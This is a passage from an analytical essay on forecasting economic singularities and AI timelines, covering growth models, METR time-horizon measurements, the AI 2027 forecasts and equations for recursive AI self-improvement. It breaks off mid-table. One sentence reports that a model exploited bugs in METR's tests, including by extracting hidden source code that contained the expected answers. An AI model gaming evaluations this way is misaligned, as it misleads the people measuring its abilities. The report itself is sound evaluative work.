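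Kremer tested the theory on population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with population for most of that time. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more people went on to have better technology and denser populations, as the theory predicts. But he had only a handful of regions to compare, and they differed in many ways besides population.

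The second of Kremer's two links no longer holds. In most of the world, people now have fewer children as they get richer, so a larger economy no longer speeds up growth in the number of people who can have ideas. This explains why the population stopped following its earlier curve. Something else could still take the place of population. If AI systems could do research as well as people, companies could turn income into more researchers by buying computers, which would restore the feedback loop.

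Closing the feedback loop doesn't guarantee that growth accelerates. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, which has long used its fastest chips to design faster ones, but whose growth slowed as it got larger. Thorstad stressed that ideas also get harder to find, which would lower ε in Kremer's equation, possibly below zero.

Hanson (2000) instead fitted the same kind of history with three exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. He wanted to know whether very high share prices could be rational, and thought that a century of economic data was too short to show how likely a huge change in growth might be. In his model, each mode multiplied the economy by a few hundred, and each new mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continues, a new mode could begin within a century and double the economy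 in days. Hanson called the data only weak evidence for this, which seems right because the pattern is based on two transitions.

Hanson's model never reaches infinity. Its growth is steady until a new mode begins, so the steady growth of recent decades is very little evidence about whether one is coming. That long steady period is evidence against a hyperbola, however, because hyperbolic growth should speed up all the time.

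### Roodman's random histories

Von Foerster's curve doesn't account for chance, so Roodman (2020) included it in his model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it measured the capacity to innovate better than population does. His main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Output accelerated even more than population because output per person was also growing. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output rose roughly with the square of population up to 1973.

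Roodman's equation combines accelerating growth with random shocks that arrive continuously. A shock has lasting effects because it changes the level of output, which determines how fast output grows next. A plague can therefore delay later growth, and an early invention can bring it forward. In one of his first twenty simulated histories, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it hasn't exploded by 5000 CE.

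Roodman then ran 10,000 simulations, each with slightly different parameters to reflect the uncertainty in fitting the model. The actual history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it never does is 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it mainly spread out the dates at which output becomes infinite.

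To test the model, he fitted it to the data up to one date, simulated forward to the next and checked where the actual figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model is right, the results should be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles, and any three consecutive results have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being above the 90th. The figure for 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and those for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four results since 1990 were all low, because growth had been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

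The line that Roodman draws through the data overestimates recent growth. It reaches $500 trillion ten years before the explosion and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies an ε of about 0.56. With that value, the formula for T requires output to have been growing at about 6.4% a year in 2019 for the explosion to come 28 years later. But output had doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7% a year.

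Roodman recognises these failures but still takes the equation seriously because standard economic theory leads to something like it. In his example, output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, so output quadruples. If people reinvest the same share of this larger output, the inputs triple in the next generation and output grows ninefold. In the generation after that, the inputs grow sevenfold and output grows 49-fold.

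The usual models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, regardless of how much anyone spends on research. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for the best known of these models, joked that passing every limit eventually is different from passing "any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman fairly points out that the steady growth in Solow's model comes from the assumption about technology. But rich countries have grown steadily over the past century, and a model that predicts acceleration has to explain that.

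Growth models can avoid a literal infinity in several ways. New ideas take time to spread, and Li and colleagues show that in their equation even a short fixed delay between an improvement and its use keeps growth finite, though it can still be extremely fast. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion if the long-run pattern continues.

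In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) keeps the median of 2047 but calls it an "outside view", a forecast from historical base rates. He contrasts it with a reasonable view based on present conditions, in which population growth slows or stops, poorer countries catch up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. He doesn't claim that the historical forecast should be preferred to the one based on present conditions.

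### Nordhaus's tests

If a singularity is approaching gradually, economic statistics should show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), and argued that the key question is how easily information and computers can replace other inputs.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily businesses switch between inputs when their relative prices change. Suppose an economy uses equal parts of computing and labour, and computing then grows a hundredfold while labour stays fixed. If the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, output grows about thirtyfold. If they are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of ½, output less than doubles, however much computing is added, because labour becomes the bottleneck.

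In the first case, computing takes over more and more of the economy and growth accelerates. Nordhaus's paper tests for this in several ways, six of which appear in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*

| If a singularity were close | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth would be accelerating | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income would be approaching 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century to get there |
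| Capital goods would be getting very cheap | Apart from computers, their prices were falling slowly |
| The capital stock would be growing much faster than output | It was not |
| Information technology would be taking over the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
| Wage growth would be accelerating | It was slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", which the forum summary takes to mean not before 2100. Vinding makes a similar point more informally, noting that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or declined a little.

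These results are strong evidence against Roodman's curve, which requires growth to be accelerating already, but much weaker evidence against a sudden change. Similar tests in 1700 would have found little sign of the Industrial Revolution. Because of the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes, the statistics may barely change until AI can do nearly all the tasks in research and production. The tests also predate today's AI systems, since the paper first appeared in 2015 and the journal version in 2021. They would be worth repeating every few years, and a rapid rise in capital's share of income would be a good reason to take the singularity more seriously.

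### What the margin of error leaves out

Much of the data behind these curves is guesswork. Bradshaw (2026) notes that accurate censuses did not exist for most of human existence, and that global ones began in earnest only in the 1950s. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose historical population figures are widely used, conceded that they had pulled numbers out of the sky, though "not often."

Figures for ancient output are even less reliable. Roodman calculated his first by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, the estimated minimum needed to survive, and his next figure is for 5,000 years later. Errors in these early figures matter most for choosing between a smooth hyperbola and Hanson's separate modes, because that choice depends on whether growth sped up gradually between the jumps. These errors can't explain why population departed from its curve after 1990, when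 the data were good.

Even with good data, the date of a singularity is hard to determine. In an earlier study described by Yakovenko, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used population data up to 2000 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for assumed singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. A small change in the exponent moves the date by decades. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit to the population data with a date of about 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

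The 1960 paper's margin of 5.5 years covered some of this uncertainty, but it assumed that the population would keep following a curve of this type. Roodman says his own range of dates has a similar limitation, since it includes random shocks and uncertainty about the parameters but not about the structure of the model.

A good fit to past data does little to reduce that uncertainty. Yakovenko's latest equation follows the hyperbola at first but then bends away, so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, when the hyperbola gives an infinite population. Yet the two curves differ by only about 2% in 1900 and about 8% in 1960, which is close to the typical error in the 1960 fit. Nobody could have used von Foerster's data to tell them apart reliably. Yakovenko's equation also has the population falling below 6 billion by 2062, but this deserves little trust because the equation forces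 the fall to mirror the rise, and there are no data from after the peak to check it against.

A forecaster who uses one of these curves therefore needs a separate credence that the curve will go on applying:

P(explosion) = P(explosion | curve holds) × P(curve holds) + P(explosion | curve fails) × P(curve fails)

Suppose someone thinks Roodman's equation has a 10% chance of holding for the rest of the century, and that if it fails, there is still a 5% chance of an economic explosion by 2100. If the equation holds, an explosion by then is almost certain, so the overall probability is about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Someone who expects an explosion in the 2040s disagrees with this person almost entirely about the equation's chance of holding, which can't be estimated from the fitted curve.

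## Forecasting when human-level AI arrives

Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do when he set his prior for AGI, and the long-run growth curves contain no data about AI. Forecasters can instead measure AI directly. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, estimate how much of it human-level AI requires, and calculate when the trend will reach that amount. The best-known early model used computing power. Most of the recent models use the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

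### Anchors from biology

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the computing-power model in 2020. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and pictured it as software that could do the work of a remote professional. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she took six estimates from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

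| Anchor | Where the estimate comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting weeks or years | 15% |
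| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The lifetime figure assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, or thirty years. The three neural-network anchors differ in how long a system must work before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Longer tasks give less feedback per unit of computation, so training takes more computation.

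Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two or three years, and spending on the largest training run to rise towards 1% of a large country's GDP. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that developers could afford the required computation by then. It reached one half around 2050.

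The anchors are so far apart that the median depends mostly on the weights assigned to them, which were Cotra's own judgement. If falling prices and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, together they halve it every fifteen months, and a tenfold reduction takes about four years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by seventeen factors of ten, or about seventy years of progress at that rate. Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that machines don't use computation the way brains do, so the amount a brain or evolution used is a very poor guide to the amount an engineer will need.

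Yudkowsky is right that we can't derive a precise compute requirement from biology, but a very wide distribution is a reasonable response to that, and can still rule out some confident views. Someone who gave transformative AI almost no chance before 2100 would have had to put nearly all the weight on the evolution anchor or beyond. GPT-4 also partly tested the low end. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the raw lifetime figure, and it could not replace remote professionals.

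In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, partly because she had adopted a lower threshold. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research might be enough, and that developers could train much of that ability on short tasks such as writing code.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure based on what AI can do rather than what it costs to train. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

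METR starts by timing people. It pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is one half), and β controls how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

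Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β is roughly 0.6. The curve gives it a 17% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month of work (167 hours). Nobody has checked that figure, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours at the time.

A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people, not by how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

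In January 2026 METR recalculated its estimates with more tasks. These are some of the results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
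| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

Measured from 2019, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196.5 days. Measured from 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and from 2024 every 89 days. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, so a forecaster has to choose which period to extrapolate. The full record has the most data. The period from 2024 best reflects how developers train models now, but it contains few models, and its faster growth might be temporary.

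### From a trend to a set of dates

For example, suppose that human-level AI research requires a 50% horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would have to grow 31-fold, which is about five doublings. Counting from its release, the horizon would reach a work-month around February 2027 with the 89-day doubling time, September 2027 with 131 days, and July 2028 with 196.5 days.

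A month may not be enough, though. The table repeats the calculation for longer requirements, counting 2,000 hours as a work-year.

| Horizon required | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196.5-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| One work-year | December 2027 | December 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten work-years | October 2028 | February 2030 | April 2032 |

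Treating all nine combinations as equally plausible gives a median arrival date of October 2028. The median moves to February 2030 for someone who is sure that AI needs a ten-year horizon. Published models do much the same with a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of combinations from continuous ranges instead of nine from a table.

Requiring more reliability also makes the forecast date later. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of about 3.3 doublings. If that ratio persists, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about ten months on the fastest trend and nearly two years on the slowest.

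Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, extrapolate the trend since 2024 and expect AI to complete tasks that involve several months of work by mid-2028. This is a cautious reading of the trend, since a task horizon that doubled every 89 days from Opus 4.5's level would exceed four work-years by then.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

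In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable methods in a review of its modelling assumptions (2026), and most of them lowered the estimates further. Using only METR's private tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

In one test, counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success improved Opus 4.6's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the fitted curve has to be shallow to allow for this, which keeps it higher on long tasks. Without the easy failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

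These errors matter less for forecasting than they seem to. A correction that lowers every horizon by 40% leaves the doubling time unchanged and delays each forecast date by about three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months if the doubling time is 131 days. An error that grows with task length matters more because it changes the slope of the trend. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates. If people tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, recent models look too good and the trend looks too steep. The choice of tasks also affects the slope: when METR changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

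By then the tests also had too few tasks difficult enough to measure the best models. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. OpenAI's model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, including by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

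In November, METR published a harder set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

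### Test tasks and ordinary work

Even a perfect measurement of these tasks would not show how well the results carry over to other work. In a METR note on the limitations of time horizons (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, points out that the tasks are self-contained and well defined, and that software can grade them, whereas most real projects depend on background knowledge and other people. Horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, but Kwa says they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans come from a very small and biased sample.

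Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with records of work inside AI companies. It puts the 80% horizon for that work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it well might take a tenth as long. A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take fifteen months on the fastest trend and nearly three years on the slowest. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem for the forecasts.

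OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours, doubling roughly every five months, which is between METR's two slower trends. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes because the October curve is flatter.

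The 80% figures are very rough, because this calculation uses only two points per month and the figures are far below the shortest tasks in it. But they suggest how both sides could be right. OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks they often fail, but improved much less at doing short tasks reliably. A forecaster who thinks automated research needs reliable workers should therefore expect it later than one who thinks people or other AI systems can easily catch the failures.

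### AI 2027 and doublings that speed up

The best-known use of METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built its timelines model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do the coding involved in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. This is narrower than human-level AI, but they expected it to speed up the research that leads there.

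One version of the model used the current 80% horizon and its doubling time to estimate when AI would reach the horizon a superhuman coder would need, then added time for the remaining gaps in cost and speed. It also accounted for AI speeding up its own development. The simulations drew each input from a range and gave median arrival dates of around 2027 or 2028.

The most disputed input was the shape of the trend. In somewhat less than half of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, is:

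4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite in under four years. This is a finite-time singularity like von Foerster's, but in task length instead of population.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that this curve had little justification and fitted past horizons poorly, and that the starting horizon had strangely little effect on the forecast. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten work-years, getting there from 15 minutes takes about 37 months with the shrinking doubling times. Getting there from 15 seconds, a horizon sixty times shorter, takes about 41 months, so the measured horizon hardly affects the forecast. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the shorter starting horizon would add more than two years.

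Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and fixed errors in the model and its description, but he still defended successively faster doublings. The basic argument, which Kwa also considers good, is that an AI able to match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must speed up first. It's also plausible that going from one-year to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

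This argument supports an acceleration at some point, but not one that starts now or shortens each doubling by 10%. The early data didn't support that either, since METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The doubling time has shortened since then, which is some evidence that doublings will keep getting shorter. But a single switch to a faster exponential in 2024 would look much the same so far, and it would never produce an infinite horizon.

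The evidence on such forecasts can shift quickly. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, noted that the scenario's accelerating curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and did not expect a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None appeared, but Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. The curve was months early, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

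### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The group replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model projects growth in computers and research staff, converts effective compute into a time horizon, and increases AI's contribution to research as AI improves. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

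The model still has an input for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa notes that changing this input alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. This input largely determines how wide the forecast is, and there is little data about it.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), one of several forecast revisions that year, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. New measurements had persuaded them that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

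In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and they added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. For example, if AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and an Automated Coder would make them 5 times as fast, uplift minus one has to double three times, from 0.5 to 4.

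Uplift is closer to the input the model requires than a test score is, but it is hard to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic staff guessed that the company's latest AI model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

The largest revision came in November, after METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this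 to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level their original scenario had placed five months later.

They now forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

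That is a big change to base on one uncertain estimate. If the overall speed-up is 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 or 2.4, respectively. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that suggests higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

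The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the authors moved in the right direction but went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and points out that small changes in an exponential's growth rate can move a forecast date a lot.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded the group's original scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. They expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, not counting any help from AI.

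It is odd that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the forecast when progress on those measures is at 75% of the predicted pace. If both findings are right, the authors underestimated how much AI at its current level of ability speeds up research, which would be a reason to expect automation sooner. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high, in which case the November revision went too far.

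### How much capability is enough

All these models need a threshold at which AI counts as capable enough, and no trend determines it. Cotra chose the weights for her anchors and later lowered the threshold. Kokotajlo cut his required horizon by a factor of three, to one year, because one AI model impressed him. That was a reasonable response to new evidence, but he had no formula for choosing one year over two years or six months.

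Even the meaning of the longer horizons is unclear. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could take over a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR couldn't tell which from its tasks at the time, because they involved no back-and-forth with a person. METR's newer tests of judgement raise a similar problem. If designing useful experiments is a separate skill from completing long, well-specified tasks, a model could have a very long horizon and still be unable to replace a researcher.

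A forecaster who uses uplift or revenue still has to decide how much of either would mean that AI has automated coding. If several methods rely on different guesses and agree, they are better evidence than one method, unless the forecaster chose each threshold while already expecting a particular date.

The choice of threshold changes the forecast date less when the trend is faster. If two people disagree by a factor of ten about the required horizon, their forecasts will be about ten months apart if horizons double every 89 days, and about twenty-one months apart if they double every 196.5 days. But Lifland and his co-authors accept that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. If none does, doubling at a constant rate never reaches the threshold, so METR's trend gives no date unless the doublings speed up.

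## When AI research would feed on itself fast enough to explode

A forecast date for automated AI research doesn't show how fast progress would be afterwards. Once AI systems do all the research, each improvement might add enough to their research ability to bring the next one sooner, or improvements might become so much harder to find that progress slows down. Economists have reduced this question to a single number and have started trying to measure it.

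### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth equation

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the simplest version of the idea:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Once AI does the design work, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example, as Thorstad reports it, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and the curve reaches infinity at 18 months.

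The ratio is true almost by definition, so whether growth explodes depends on how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom suggested that it might fall in just this way. He thought past progress in computing was consistent with a roughly constant effort doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, which would mean that each extra unit of capacity was getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that past effort was far from constant. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, the research effort needed to double the capacity of computer chips rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

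Modern models separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems, so that each can have its own value. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. E is research effort, counted in effective researchers. If E doubles, progress becomes 2^λ times as fast. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which shows what β does:

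growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a constant number of researchers, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, because the easy ideas have gone.

As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies can hire. After full automation it depends on the software. If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of them on the same machines, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues assume the same for improvements that make AI researchers more capable instead of cheaper, though they call this "potentially questionable". Replacing E with a multiple of A gives:

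growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ > β, or equivalently if r = λ/β > 1. The equation is the same as the one behind von Foerster's population curve, with λ − β in place of ε.

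Economists call r the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the input makes the software four times as good.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example with exponents λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill's (2025) Epoch AI post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

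If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, five weeks bring as much progress as a year does today. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and if the pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months.

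Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700. The example therefore fits almost seven years of that kind of progress into seventeen months.

The result depends heavily on r. The table keeps β at 1 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
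|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 years | 0.04 times |
| 0.8 | 6 years | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 3.4 years | the same |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 3.5 times |
| 1.5 | 15 months | 23 times |
| 1.9 | 10 months | about 270 times |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but the danger doesn't change sharply at 1. Nine doublings take 2.1 years if r is 1.2 and 6 years if it is 0.8, and a society might struggle to adapt to either pace.

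The speed also depends on the exponents themselves, not just their ratio. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

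But the example leaves out the sudden growth of the workforce when automation arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a day. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands of people.

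With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that that jump, to ten thousand times as many researchers, would speed up progress about 400,000-fold overnight, which is absurd. As Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, but experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It's a reasonable way to judge whether progress would speed up or slow down, but a poor guide to the first few months after automation.

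### How researchers estimate r

If software has been improving at a steady percentage rate, the effects of λ and β must have balanced each other. It follows that:

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

If software gets three times as efficient every year while research effort doubles, then r, the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates, is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6.

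The formula is simple, but nobody has good data to put into it. To measure effort, Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language processing. They compared these counts with estimates of how quickly software in each field had improved. For language models, they also measured effort using OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rougher calculation from growth rates across the leading companies. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had earlier studied computer chess.

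| Source | Field and measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | – |
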